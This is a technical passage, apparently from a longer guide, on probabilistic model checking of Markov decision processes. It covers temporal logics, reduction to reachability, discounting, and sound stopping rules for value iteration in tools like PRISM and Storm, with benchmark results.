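The other basic question in verification is how much time or energy a task uses, or how many packets it loses, on average before it finishes. PRISM's *Reward-based properties*, a page of the tool's manual, defines this expected cost as infinite if the run might never reach the target. In the five-state example, with a cost of 1 per step, slow and return reaches the goal after 14 steps on average. Quick and gamble ends after 2 steps but fails half the time, so its expected cost is infinite. Without this rule, quick and gamble would have the lower expected cost, because failing also ends the run.

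The rule doesn't help when every policy may fail, because every policy then has infinite cost. An alternative is to average the cost over successful runs only. Baier and colleagues note that this average is harder to optimise, because the best policy may need memory.

### Two temporal logics

A temporal logic is a formal language for statements about how a system behaves over time. Besides F, its main operators are X ("in the next state"), G ("always") and U ("until"). For example, `!hazard U goal` is true of a run that reaches the goal and avoids the hazard until then. An operator can have a step limit, as in `F<=10 goal`.

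Linear temporal logic (LTL) describes single runs, and its operators can be nested freely. `G F a` means that `a` happens infinitely often, and `F G a` means that `a` holds from some point on. `G (request -> F response)` means that every request eventually gets a response. A probability operator encloses the whole formula.

In probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), each temporal operator must have its own probability bound. The result is true or false in each state, and it can be part of a larger formula. Compare these two requirements:

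- PCTL: `P>=0.9 [F P>=0.99 [G safe]]`. With probability at least 0.9, the run reaches a state from which it will stay safe forever with probability at least 0.99.
- LTL inside a probability operator: `P>=0.9 [F G safe]`. With probability at least 0.9, the run is safe forever from some point on.

A tool checks a PCTL formula from the inside out, finding the states where each part is true. The running time is polynomial in the size of the MDP and linear in the length of the formula. Checking an LTL formula takes much longer in the worst case. PRISM accepts both logics, and Storm uses an extended subset of PRISM's property language.

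### From an LTL formula to reachability

To find the probability of an LTL formula, a model checker turns it into a reachability problem. Consider a delivery robot that has to visit room A, then room B, and never enter stairwell C:

`F (A & F B) & G !C`

The robot starts in a hall and can move as follows.

| Place | Action | Next place |
|---|---|---|
| hall | go to A | A with probability 0.9, C with probability 0.1 |
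| hall | go to B | B with probability 0.8, hall with probability 0.2 |
| A | leave | hall |
| B | stay | B |
| B | leave | hall |
| C | (only one) | C |

The tool translates the formula into an automaton, a finite machine that reads the run place by place and records its progress. Here four states are enough: "waiting for A", "waiting for B", "done" and "failed". Visiting B before A changes nothing, and entering C leads permanently to "failed". The automaton accepts a run that remains in "done" forever. For LTL in general, the tool uses a deterministic Rabin automaton, whose acceptance condition lists states that the run must visit infinitely often and states that it may visit only finitely often. In a deterministic automaton, the current state and input determine exactly one next state. This matters because a nondeterministic automaton would have to guess the outcomes of future chance events.

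Taking the product of the automaton with the MDP gives a new MDP in which each state is a pair of a place and an automaton state. The robot can reach 8 of the 16 possible pairs. In the original model the robot needs memory, because from the hall it must first go to A and later to B. The automaton state records this progress, so a memoryless policy is enough in the product.

**Finding the accepting end components.** An end component is a set of states, together with some of their actions, in which the agent can stay forever and get from any state to any other. The hall and B, both paired with "done", form an end component with the actions *go to B*, *stay* and *leave*. It excludes *go to A* because that action might lead to C. This end component is accepting because a run that stays in it satisfies the formula. The hall and B also form an end component when paired with "waiting for A", but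 that one isn't accepting because a robot that stays there never visits A.

Baier and colleagues credit Luca de Alfaro with the observation that, under any policy, a run eventually stays in some end component with probability 1 and visits all of its states infinitely often. In an accepting end component, the agent can satisfy the formula with probability 1. The highest probability of satisfying the formula is therefore the highest probability of ever reaching an accepting end component, which the tool computes. The robot gets to A with probability 0.9, returns to the hall, and tries to reach B until it succeeds, so its highest probability of satisfying the formula is 0.9.

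A small change to the model shows how strict the word "never" is. Suppose that every step from B has a 1 percent chance of ending in C. The robot can still complete both visits with probability 0.9, but afterwards it has nowhere safe to stay, because the hall only leads back to A or B. No accepting end component remains, and the answer is 0. The user may have meant that the robot should avoid C only until the job is done:

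`!C U (A & (!C U B))`

This formula still has probability 0.9. It is co-safe, meaning that any run that satisfies it does so within a finite time. For co-safe formulas, the tool does not need end components and only computes the probability of reaching "done".

The last step is an undiscounted reachability problem for every formula, so solving these problems is much of a model checker's work. The automaton usually accounts for most of the computation. Translating the formula can make it exponentially larger, and making the automaton deterministic can enlarge it exponentially again. Baier and colleagues note that no algorithm can avoid this doubly exponential running time in the worst case. However, requirements are usually short, and the running time is only polynomial in the size of the MDP.

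### What PRISM, Storm and the Modest Toolset compute

All three tools compute reachability probabilities and expected rewards up to a target. The table shows typical queries and their answers for state I of the five-state example, with a reward of 1 per step.

| Query | Meaning | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| `Pmax=? [F "goal"]` | highest probability of ever reaching the goal | 1 |
| `Pmin=? [F "goal"]` | lowest probability of ever reaching the goal | 0 |
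| `Pmax=? [F "dead_end"]` | highest probability of ever reaching the dead end | 0.5 |
| `Pmax=? [F<=4 "goal"]` | highest probability of reaching the goal within 4 steps | 0.576 |
| `Rmin=? [F "goal"]` | lowest expected number of steps to the goal | 14 |
| `Rmax=? [F "goal"]` | highest expected number of steps to the goal | infinite |

Step-bounded queries are the simplest to solve because they are finite-horizon problems, so a query with a limit of k steps takes k Bellman updates. If values start at 1 for the goal and 0 for every other state, the first four updates give 0, 0.5, 0.54 and 0.576 for state I.

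If actions have different costs and the limit is on total cost, the tool needs a value for every state and every remaining budget. Baier and colleagues describe an algorithm that computes these values for budgets of 0, 1, 2 and so on. A budget of a million takes seven digits to write but requires about a million rounds, so the running time is exponential in the length of the input. The problem is PSPACE-hard even for MDPs without loops, which makes a polynomial algorithm very unlikely.

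PRISM can also compute the expected reward at a given step or over the first t steps. It supports long-run average rewards only for models without choices. Both PRISM and Storm can handle several objectives in one query. Storm also supports queries about conditional probabilities. In the board game, for instance, given that the raven at some point gets within one step of the orchard, the highest probability of winning is 0.32, about half the overall figure.

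### Discounted rewards in the tools

PRISM had no discounting for many years. Susu (2010) asked on the tool's user forum, in the thread *Discounted rewards and infinite time horizon in PRISM*, whether PRISM could discount rewards. Dave Parker, one of PRISM's developers, replied that this wasn't implemented but should be easy to add. Another user asked in 2022, received directions to the relevant functions, and had a working version two weeks later. Susu and Parker also lacked a common vocabulary. Susu doubted that the expected reward up to a target was an infinite-horizon property, since every run that reaches the target is finite. Parker answered that these runs have no bound on their length and that he wasn't sure how to classify the property. Planning researchers would call it indefinite-horizon.

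Storm and PRISM now both support discounting. Storm added discounted properties for MDPs and Markov chains (MDPs without choices) in version 1.11.0, released in September 2025. PRISM added discounted rewards for the same two kinds of model in version 4.11, released on 9 October 2026. In PRISM, `Rmax=? [C{discount=0.9}]` gives the highest expected discounted total reward.

PRISM's discounting option applies only to accumulated rewards, and the P operator has no discounted form. A user who wants the discounted reachability value has to put a reward of 1 on the transition into the target. PRISM counts steps from 0, so a run that reaches the target after N steps contributes γᴺ⁻¹.

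Verification researchers had worked on discounting before these releases. In *Markov Automata on Discount!*, Butkova, Wimmer and Hermanns study models that wait for a random time in some states and make instantaneous choices in others. They discount rewards by elapsed time, so a reward at time t is multiplied by e^(−βt) for some rate β. Instantaneous steps cause no discounting, which avoids the board game's problem with the number of transitions per round.

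Merging each chain of instantaneous choices into one is an obvious way to solve such a model, but it can produce 2ⁿ combined actions when there are n such states with two actions each. Butkova and colleagues avoid this by solving an undiscounted total-reward problem on an MDP whose size is proportional to the original model's. Their method handled models with hundreds of thousands of states.

### Discounting inside the specification

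Some researchers have put the discount into the requirement. In *Discounting the future in systems theory*, de Alfaro, Henzinger and Majumdar (2003) argue that, for a system that never stops, a possible bug in the far future is less troubling than one today. They define discounted versions of the ω-regular properties, which include every property expressible in LTL.

*Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL* studies a logic in which a formula has a value between 0 and 1 on each run, instead of being true or false. With discount factor λ, "eventually p" has value λⁿ if p first holds at step n, and "always p" has value 1 − λⁿ if p first fails at step n. "Not" turns a value v into 1 − v, "or" takes the larger of two values, and "and" the smaller. A policy's value is the average over its runs.

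De Alfaro and colleagues name two mathematical benefits of their theory: small changes to a system cause only small changes in its values, and programs can compute these values to any desired precision. The undiscounted theory lacks the first benefit. If a machine is safe now and has a probability of 10⁻⁶ of failing at each step, the probability that it stays safe forever is 0, but it would be 1 if the failure probability were exactly 0. With λ = 0.99, the discounted value of "always safe" is about 0.9999 in the first case and 1 in the second. This matters because engineers usually have to estimate such probabilities. *Model checking discounted temporal properties* (de Alfaro, Faella and colleagues, 2005) applies discounting to CTL, the non-probabilistic ancestor of PCTL.

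*Discounting in LTL* (Almagor, Boker and Kupferman, 2014) adds discounted operators to LTL's ordinary ones. The discount can be any function of the delay that falls steadily towards 0, such as λⁱ or 1/(i + 1). The systems have no probabilities, and a system's value is that of its worst run. For example, if every request must get a response and the waiting time is discounted by 0.9 per step, the system's value is 0.9 raised to the longest wait. A value of 0.59 then means that no response takes longer than 5 steps.

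Almagor and colleagues give an algorithm that decides whether a system's value reaches a given threshold. It works because a discounted event can no longer affect the answer after a certain delay. With a discount of 0.9 and a threshold of 0.5, "eventually p" passes exactly when p happens within 6 steps, since 0.9⁶ is 0.53 and 0.9⁷ is 0.48. For exponential discounts, this decision problem is in the same complexity class as ordinary LTL model checking. Adding an operator that averages two values makes some questions about the logic undecidable. *Near-Optimal Scheduling for LTL with Future Discounting* (2014) uses the extended logic to look for good schedules, and *Discounting in Strategy Logic* (2023) adds discounted operators to a logic about what groups of agents can achieve.

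These values are much harder to interpret once the model has probabilities. A value of 0.5 for "eventually p" at λ = 0.99 could mean that every run reaches p at step 69, or that half the runs reach p at once and the other half never do. A safety engineer would regard these as very different systems. The value combines how likely an event is with how late it comes, so a limit of 10⁻⁶ on the value doesn't limit either one.

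Discounting can give even a contradiction a high value. "p always holds, and p eventually fails" is false of every run, so its undiscounted probability is 0. *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL* shows what happens to this formula when the agent can choose how long to remain in a state where p holds. At λ = 0.99, leaving after 69 steps gives each half of the formula, and therefore the whole formula, a value of about 0.5. According to the paper, a preference for prompt success is desirable, but it may require more complex strategies that balance competing parts of a formula. No system can meet this requirement, so a value of 0.5 doesn't guarantee that a system meets it.

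If all operators in the formula share one discount factor, a program can translate the formula into discounted rewards on a product MDP and compute an optimal policy. But with several factors, computing an optimal policy for a known MDP was still an open problem in 2023.

A model checker can handle uncertain probabilities without discounting. In the board game, Volk and colleagues replaced each die probability of 1/6 by the interval from 5/36 to 7/36. The players' best winning probability was then 0.43 with the least favourable die the intervals allow and 0.80 with the most favourable. If the machine's probability of failure per step lies between 0 and 10⁻⁶, its probability of staying safe forever can be either 0 or 1, but its risk of failure over 10,000 steps is at most 1 percent.

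## Computing reachability without discounting when the state is visible

Most of a model checker's queries end in a reachability problem on an MDP. The Bellman update for this problem has no rewards and no γ. Target states have value 1, and every other state gets

V(s) = maxₐ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

with min instead of max if the query asks for the lowest probability. When γ is below 1, the update is a contraction, so its equation has one solution and a small last change limits the remaining error. Both guarantees disappear at γ = 1. Model checkers nevertheless ran value iteration for years and stopped it once the values barely changed, a practice that *Correct Approximation of Stationary Distributions* (2023) describes as a "best-effort solution without any actual guarantees". Two research groups independently published a sound stopping rule in 2014.

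### An equation with too many solutions

Suppose a state has two actions. One stays put, and the other reaches the target with probability 0.5 and a dead end otherwise. The equation for the state's value is

x = max(x, 0.5)

The true value is 0.5, because an agent that stays forever never arrives. But every number from 0.5 to 1 solves the equation. A value of 0.7 for staying, for example, depends on a value of 0.7 one step later, and so on, without the agent ever reaching the target. The update also doesn't bring guesses closer together. It leaves 0.6 and 0.9 unchanged, so the gap between them stays at 0.3 however often the program repeats it.

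With a discount factor, the equation becomes x = max(γx, 0.5γ). No positive x equals γx, so the only solution is x = 0.5γ.

The true reachability probabilities are always the smallest solution of the equations, and assigning 1 to every state is a solution in every model (Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues, 2025, *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs*).

The five-state example has false solutions too. Take the highest probability of ever reaching the dead end, which is 0.5. The equations are

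- V(I) = max(0.9 V(I) + 0.1 V(T), V(B)), for slow and quick
- V(B) = max(V(I), 0.5), for return and gamble
- V(T) = 0.2 V(B)

The true values are 0.5 for I and B and 0.1 for T, but 0.9 for I and B and 0.18 for T also satisfy all three equations. The agent can move between I and B forever by playing quick and return, so these two states form an end component. In any end component of a maximisation problem, a program can give all the states the same value above the true one and still satisfy the equations.

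When value iteration starts from 0, its values after n updates are the best probabilities of reaching the target within n steps, and these rise towards the true probabilities as n grows. To get an upper bound as well, a program can also start from 1. *Monte Carlo Tree Search for Verifying Reachability in Markov Decision Processes* (2018) notes that these upper values can stay above the true probabilities forever, often at the useless bound of 1.

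### Simplifying the model first

Tools fix this before the numerical computation starts by finding the states whose probability of reaching the target is exactly 0 or 1, which takes only a graph search. For a maximum probability, the states with value 0 are those with no path to the target.

To find the states with value 1, the program searches repeatedly, starting with all states as candidates. In each round it allows only actions that are sure to stay inside the candidate set, and it removes the states from which these actions give no path to the target. It stops when a round removes nothing. For reaching the goal in the five-state example, the first round removes the dead end. The second round excludes gamble, which might lead there, but I, T and B still have a path to the goal through slow and return, so all three can reach it with probability 1. The search needs no arithmetic because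 the result depends only on which transitions are possible, not on how probable they are.

The next step is to collapse end components. The program replaces each maximal end component (one that no larger end component contains) with a single state that keeps only the actions that can leave it. This doesn't change the maximum probability, because an agent inside the component can get to any of its exits with certainty. In the dead-end query, I and B become one state C, which keeps slow and gamble:

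V(C) = max(0.9 V(C) + 0.1 V(T), 0.5), with V(T) = 0.2 V(C)

Slow is now worth 0.92 V(C), which can't equal V(C) unless both are 0. The only solution is V(C) = 0.5.

Minimum probabilities are simpler to compute. An agent that wants to avoid the target can stay in an end component forever, so every state in an end component outside the target has value 0.

After these steps, every run eventually reaches either the target or a state of value 0, whatever the policy. *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs* (Kohlen, Schäffeler and colleagues, 2025) gives the rate. Let η be the smallest transition probability, and let I be a number of steps within which every state can reach the target or a state of value 0 under every policy. Then a run reaches one of them within I steps with probability at least ηᴵ, so a block of I updates multiplies the gap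 between two estimates by at most 1 − ηᴵ. This restores the contraction in a weaker form, with a factor that depends on the model. With η = 0.5 and I = 20, the factor is about 0.999999 for every 20 updates.

### When the values barely change

Value iteration can converge slowly even on a model with a single state that moves to the target with probability 0.01, to a dead end with probability 0.01, and otherwise stays where it is. The probability of eventually reaching the target from this state is 0.5. Starting from 0, value iteration gives 0.5(1 − 0.98ⁿ) after n updates, and the remaining error is always 49 times the latest change. If both probabilities of leaving are 10⁻⁷, the first update changes the value from 0 to 10⁻⁷. A program that stops when values change by less than 10⁻⁶ then returns 10⁻⁷ instead of 0.5.

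Hartmanns and colleagues built a harder test called Mₙ by adding choices to a Markov chain that Haddad and Monmege published in 2014. Its 2n + 1 states are numbered from −n to n. State n is the target and −n is a dead end. From state 0, a coin flip leads to 1 or −1. Every other state has two actions, *move* and *jump*. *Move* goes one step further from 0 with probability 1/2 and back to 0 otherwise. *Jump* goes to n or −n with probability 1/2 each.

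The best policy moves in every state except −(n − 1), where it jumps because another step outward would lose. Each attempt from 0 then wins with probability 2/2ⁿ, loses with probability 1/2ⁿ, and otherwise returns to 0. The maximum probability of winning is therefore 2/3, and by symmetry the minimum is 1/3.

At n = 20, value iteration returned 0.500 for the maximum and 0.247 for the minimum, both in Storm and in mcsta, the Modest Toolset's model checker for MDPs. Both numbers result from the stopping rule. Jumping gives every state a value of 0.5 almost at once. State 0 can improve on this only because of the higher values near state n, and each step along the chain halves that advantage. At state 0 the advantage is 2⁻²¹, or about 0.0000005. This is less than a millionth of the current value, so with the usual threshold of 10⁻⁶ the program stops.

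For the minimum, the value rises steadily towards 1/3. Both tools update states in place, so one sweep through the model amounts to one attempt from state 0 and closes about 3/2²⁰ of the remaining gap. When the value reaches 0.247, a sweep adds only a millionth of it, so the program stops. A stricter threshold helps at n = 20 but fails at some larger n.

### Interval iteration

Interval iteration runs value iteration from below and from above. The lower sequence starts at 1 for the target and 0 elsewhere, and the upper sequence starts at 0 for states that can't reach the target and 1 elsewhere.

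The bounds hold because the update is monotone, meaning that larger inputs never give smaller outputs. If every value in a vector is at most the true value, this remains so after an update, because the update leaves the true values unchanged. The same argument works from above. The program can therefore stop after any number of updates and still have correct bounds. When the two sequences differ by less than 2ε everywhere, their midpoint is within ε of the true value.

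The dead-end query shows the effect of collapsing. The table gives the bounds for I and B, which are merged into C in the first two columns of values.

| Updates | Lower bound, collapsed | Upper bound, collapsed | Upper bound, not collapsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.92 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.72 | 1 |
| 8 | 0.5 | 0.56 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

Most of the computation here lowers the upper bound, since the lower bound was exact after one update. Without the upper bound, the program could not have verified that the lower bound was exact.

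Interval iteration is correct on M₂₀ but slow. It takes about 14 million updates to reach a gap of 10⁻⁶, and Kohlen and colleagues' bound guarantees that gap only after about 290 million. For very large n, the true improvement per update is smaller than the spacing between floating-point numbers, so the bounds stop moving.

Expected costs need one more step, because they have no universal upper bound, such as 1 for probabilities. The program has to derive a finite starting bound from the model, and this bound can be far above the true value. For the average number of steps in Haddad and Monmege's chain with n = 20, one general formula gives a starting bound of about 22 million, while the true average is about 1.6 million.

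### Sound value iteration

*Sound Value Iteration* (2018), by Tim Quatmann and Joost-Pieter Katoen, replaces the upper sequence with a calculation about retries. For a Markov chain, the program computes two numbers for every undecided state s, meaning a state whose value the graph search hasn't settled:

- reachₖ(s), the probability of reaching the target within k steps
- stayₖ(s), the probability of still being in an undecided state after k steps

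The value of s is reachₖ(s) plus stayₖ(s) times an average of the values of the undecided states where the run may be after k steps. If every undecided state has a value between l and u, then

reachₖ(s) + stayₖ(s) · l ≤ V(s) ≤ reachₖ(s) + stayₖ(s) · u

The same inequality provides l and u. Let s be an undecided state with the highest value, v. Then v ≤ reachₖ(s) + stayₖ(s) · v, so v ≤ reachₖ(s) / (1 − stayₖ(s)). Since s is unknown, the program takes the largest such ratio over all undecided states as u and the smallest as l. The program stops when the resulting bounds on V(s) are close enough.

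On the one-state model with a 0.98 chance of staying, the ratio after one step is 0.01/(1 − 0.98) = 0.5, and because there is only one undecided state, both bounds are 0.5. *Sound Value Iteration for Simple Stochastic Games* (Azeem, Kretinsky and Weininger, 2025) reports that on this model interval iteration needs 682 iterations for a precision of 10⁻⁶, while sound value iteration needs 1. One iteration is enough whatever the two probabilities are, because the formula sums all the retries at once. In larger models the undecided states differ from one another, so l and u differ at first and the advantage is smaller.

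In an MDP, the two numbers also depend on the policy. The program maximises reachₖ + stayₖ · u rather than reachₖ alone, because an action that is unlikely to reach the goal soon may keep the run in a state from which it is likely to reach the goal later. Kohlen and colleagues report that the published pseudocode has a subtle omission, which matters on only 1 of the 78 models in the standard benchmark collection.

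### Optimistic value iteration

Hartmanns and Kaminski (2019), in *Optimistic Value Iteration*, start from the observation that value iteration usually gets close to the truth quickly and only lacks a proof of it. Their algorithm guesses an upper bound and then tries to prove the guess. *Certificates for Probabilistic Pushdown Automata via Optimistic Value Iteration* (2023) describes the steps, which are roughly as follows:

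1. Run ordinary value iteration from below until the values change by less than some threshold, and call the result l.
2. Guess the upper bound u = l + ε.
3. Update u once. If no state's value rises, return l and u.
4. Otherwise refine the guess with further updates. If it still fails the test, go back to step 1 with a smaller threshold.

The test in step 3 proves that u is an upper bound on the true values. If one update raises no value in u, then by monotonicity no later update does either. Value iteration from 0 starts at or below u, so by monotonicity it never exceeds u. Since it converges to the true values, they can't exceed u either.

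In the earlier one-state model with ε = 0.001, if value iteration stops too early, at 0.49, the guess is 0.491. The update turns it into 0.98 × 0.491 + 0.01 = 0.49118, which is higher, so the program rejects the guess. If value iteration reaches 0.4995, the guess is 0.5005 and the update gives 0.50049, which is lower, so the program accepts it. A bad stopping rule in step 1 now makes the program slower but doesn't make its answer wrong.

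Hartmanns and Kaminski presented the algorithm as needing no prior transformation of the model. Its bounds are correct without one, but later experiments by Hartmanns and colleagues showed that the program may never find a guess that passes. Several benchmarks with end components finished only after the tool had collapsed those components.

### When a second player also chooses

In a stochastic game, an opponent who wants to keep the agent from the target chooses the actions in some of the states. Collapsing an end component is no longer correct, because its states can have different values, for example when one player controls the exit from one state but not from another.

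The usual alternative, deflating, keeps all the states, looks for sets where the play might cycle, and lowers their upper bounds to the best value available on leaving. In the dead-end query, it would lower the bounds of I and B from 1 to 0.92 once T's bound had dropped to 0.2, since slow is then worth 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2.

Azeem and colleagues extended sound value iteration to such games. They couldn't deflate directly, because the method stores reachₖ and stayₖ rather than an upper bound for each state. They also had to distinguish four kinds of update. They present the result as theory for later tools and don't claim a faster program. In concurrent games the players move simultaneously and may have to randomise, which makes the sets harder to identify. *Stopping Criteria for Value Iteration on Concurrent Stochastic Reachability and Safety Games* (2025) gives the first sound stopping rule for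 value iteration on these games and leaves an efficient implementation to future work.

### The linear program

The test in optimistic value iteration also leads to an exact method. Any vector that no update raises is an upper bound on the true values, and the true values are themselves such a vector. They are therefore the smallest one, and a program can look for it directly:

minimise Σₛ xₛ
subject to xₛ ≥ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) xₛ′ for every non-target state s and every action a
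xₛ = 1 for every target state, and 0 ≤ xₛ ≤ 1 for the rest

False solutions do not affect the result here. For the state with a staying action, the constraints are x ≥ x, which is always true, and x ≥ 0.5, so the minimum is 0.5. For minimum probabilities, the program maximises the sum and reverses the inequalities, and false solutions can then give a wrong answer. The constraints x ≤ x and x ≤ 0.5 give 0.5, although an agent that stays forever has probability 0 of arriving. The graph search therefore has to set such states to 0 first.

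The answer is exact in theory, but most solvers use floating-point numbers and accept a constraint that fails by less than some tolerance, often 10⁻⁶. This tolerance may guarantee little about the answer, as Mₙ shows. If state 0 has the wrong value 0.5 and the other states have the values that follow from it, every constraint holds except the one for state 0, which fails by only 2⁻⁽ⁿ⁺¹⁾. Once this number is below the tolerance, the solver can accept 0.5 as the answer.

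Hartmanns and colleagues measured the largest n for which the solvers Gurobi and HiGHS were correct to within 0.01. Both solvers had the same limit at every tolerance, and these limits are exactly the ones this arithmetic gives.

| Tolerance | Largest n solved correctly | Violation at that n | Violation at n + 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 12 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 6.1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 10⁻⁵ | 15 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 7.6 × 10⁻⁶ |
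| 10⁻⁶ | 18 | 1.9 × 10⁻⁶ | 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 10⁻⁷ | 22 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 6.0 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 10⁻⁸ | 25 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 7.5 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 10⁻⁹ | 28 | 1.9 × 10⁻⁹ | 9.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

No tolerance works for all models. Storm's exact engine, which calculates with fractions, solved these models correctly but took longer.

### Policy iteration

Without discounting, policy iteration must switch actions only when the new action is strictly better. In the five-state example, the policy that uses slow and return reaches the goal with probability 1 from I, T and B. In I, quick leads to B, whose value is also 1, so quick ties with slow. Switching to quick gives a policy that moves between I and B forever and reaches the goal with probability 0.

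Inexact evaluation is harder to fix. Hartmanns and colleagues prove that policy iteration can end far from the optimum even if every evaluation is accurate to within ε. In their example, the agent chooses between two actions in a starting state. Action a leads to a state from which the agent wins with probability 0.1. Action b leads to a state from which the agent wins with probability δ/2, loses with probability δ/2, and otherwise returns to the start. An agent that always chooses b wins half the time.

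Let ε be 10⁻⁶ and δ be 2 × 10⁻⁶, and suppose the algorithm starts with the policy that chooses a. Using b once and then following this policy has a true value of 0.1 + 0.4δ = 0.1000008. An evaluation accurate to 10⁻⁶ may give a the value 0.100001, so a looks better and the algorithm stops at a policy with value 0.1 instead of 0.5. The advantage of b comes from repeating it, and a single use adds only 8 × 10⁻⁷.

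The program can avoid the error by evaluating policies in exact arithmetic. It can also compute lower and upper bounds for each action and accept a comparison only if one action's lower bound is above the others' upper bounds. Storm's ordinary policy iteration was right on Mₙ up to n = 20.

### Worst cases

Without discounting, linear programming solves reachability in polynomial time, but value iteration and policy iteration, which are polynomial under a fixed discount factor, can take exponentially long. Value iteration may need on the order of 2ⁿ updates if a run has to win n coin flips in a row. John Fearnley proved in 2010 that policy iteration can also take exponentially many steps.

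Adding a deadline can make the problem harder. Value iteration finds a best policy for a given number of steps by computing one step at a time, but this problem is EXPTIME-complete if the input gives that number in binary. It therefore has no polynomial-time algorithm, although the problem without a deadline does.

Most tools use value iteration by default despite its running time. It stores only a few numbers per state and, unlike linear programming solvers, can run on compressed representations of very large models.

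In *Value Iteration with Guessing for Markov Chains and Markov Decision Processes*, Chatterjee, JafariRaviz and colleagues (2025) note that interval, sound and optimistic value iteration all share the exponential worst case, and give a method that avoids it for Markov chains. They guess the values of a few well-chosen states. Fixing these values makes the rest of the model easier to solve, and updating a guessed state once then shows whether its guess was too high or too low.

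In Haddad and Monmege's chain, which is Mₙ without the jumps, every loop passes through state 0. If a program fixes the value of state 0 at 0.4, the rest of the chain has no loops, and for n = 20, 20 updates solve it exactly. Updating state 0 then gives slightly more than 0.4, so the guess was too low. If each guess halves the range of possible values, 20 guesses bring the program within 10⁻⁶ of the true value. This takes about 400 updates instead of some 20 million.

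Most chains need more than one guessed state. The algorithm chooses these states with a breadth-first search that takes almost linear time. The number of updates is then at most (|S| · log(1/ε) / η) raised to a power proportional to √|S|, where |S| is the number of states. For 10,000 states, that exponent is on the order of 100 instead of 10,000. The running time is still far from polynomial, and the theorem covers only Markov chains.

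For MDPs, Chatterjee, JafariRaviz and colleagues offer a practical variant, which Storm has included since version 1.11.0. They tested it on 474 examples. On 170 of them every method took less than a tenth of a second, and on 135 the methods were within 10 percent of each other. The new variant was fastest on 86, with an average speedup of at least 1.27 over each older method. On the remaining 83, an older method was faster by an average factor of at most 1.15. These differences are small and may depend on the computer. Hartmanns and colleagues found that, on more than ten benchmarks, two algorithms could differ by 30 percent on one computer and hardly at all on another.

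### What the benchmarks found

The first version of the guide by Hartmanns and colleagues compared the methods in 2023 on 367 instances of the Quantitative Verification Benchmark Set, a standard collection of models and queries. Optimistic value iteration was the fastest of the floating-point methods that gave no wrong answers. Plain value iteration was a little faster but sometimes wrong.

A second test used 200 models from a runtime-monitoring study, built to estimate the risk of letting a machine keep running. Like Mₙ, they contain many transitions back to the start. Gurobi solved each linear program in under a second, but 45 of the 200 answers were wrong, and most of those were 0. Optimistic value iteration gave no wrong answers but finished only 116 models. For an engineer deciding whether to stop a machine, no answer is better than an incorrect risk estimate of 0. Exact policy iteration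 did best among the methods that calculate with fractions.

The models in the benchmark collection contained no end components apart from trivial ones such as dead ends. For the 2026 version, Hartmanns and colleagues assembled a more varied set of 80 instances, including 12 chosen for their end components, and allowed 15 minutes per instance. They counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the reference result by more than 0.1 percent. Reference results were available for 71 of the 80 instances.

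| Method | Tool | Not found wrong | Wrong | No result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value iteration | Storm | 74 | 5 | 1 |
| Value iteration | mcsta | 72 | 7 | 1 |
| Optimistic value iteration | Storm | 77 | 0 | 3 |
| Interval iteration | Storm | 77 | 0 | 3 |
| Linear program, Gurobi | Storm | 47 | 1 | 32 |
| Linear program, COPT | mcsta | 44 | 1 | 35 |
| Linear program, SoPlex with fractions | Storm | 10 | 0 | 70 |
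| Linear program, Z3 with fractions | Storm | 1 | 0 | 79 |

The polynomial method was usually the slowest. Tightening Gurobi's tolerance to 10⁻⁹ removed its wrong answers on this set, while loosening it to 10⁻³ produced nine. Policy iteration's results depended heavily on how the program evaluated each policy. Some approximate evaluators led to as many as ten wrong answers, while exact evaluation gave none. Exact evaluation also solved more instances than its floating-point counterpart, perhaps because rounding errors cause needless policy changes.

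An implementation of a sound algorithm can still give wrong answers. In mcsta, optimistic value iteration gave 2 wrong answers, sound value iteration gave 13 and interval iteration gave 12, but none of the three gave any in Storm. Hartmanns and colleagues suspect a bug in the code that collapses end components.

Their experiments also undermine some common advice. Graph search often slowed mcsta down, and collapsing slowed Storm down on several of the models that contain end components. Storing the states in random order made value iteration two to eight times slower. Picking the best method for each model was much faster than using any single method throughout. The guide still recommends optimistic value iteration as a sensible default, and suggests trying about four configurations if a model takes too long.

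### Certificates and verified programs

Bugs like those in mcsta make it hard for users to know whether to trust a result. Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues address this by having the model checker produce a certificate, a small set of numbers that a separate, much simpler program can check.

The certificate for an upper bound is the vector x of claimed bounds. The checker updates x once and confirms that no value rises, which proves the bound for the reason given under optimistic value iteration. This works for every finite MDP, with or without end components.

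Lower bounds need an extra condition, because false solutions can also satisfy the matching condition that no update lowers a value. In the state that can stay or gamble for 0.5, the false claim x = 0.9 passes, since max(0.9, 0.5) = 0.9. The certificate for a maximum probability therefore includes a rank for each state, which is an upper bound on its distance from the target, counting only actions that justify the claimed value. At x = 0.9, only staying justifies the value, and staying never gets closer to the target. The rank would have to exceed itself by one, so it must be infinite, and the checker rejects a positive claim with an infinite rank. At x = 0.5, gambling also justifies the value, so the rank is 1 and the certificate is valid.

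The researchers proved the method correct in Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks mathematical proofs, and generated the certificate checker from that proof. The checker calculates with exact fractions, but interval iteration normally rounds, which often moves a value slightly in the wrong direction for the certificate to be valid. It helps to always round lower bounds down and upper bounds up, or to average each new value with the old one, which slows convergence but makes the sequence move clearly in one direction. With these changes in Storm, the researchers certified reference results for the standard benchmark collection, and checking the certificates exposed bugs in their own code.

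Kohlen and colleagues verified a solver in Isabelle/HOL. They proved that interval iteration gives correct bounds and converges, then refined the algorithm step by step into efficient low-level code, proving each step correct. The code rounds lower bounds down and upper bounds up, so the true probability stays between them despite rounding errors. The convergence proof assumes exact real numbers, so it doesn't carry over to floating-point arithmetic. In tests on 49 instances with between one million and 100 million states, the verified code nevertheless always converged to a precision of 10⁻⁶, and it was about as fast as mcsta's unverified versions.

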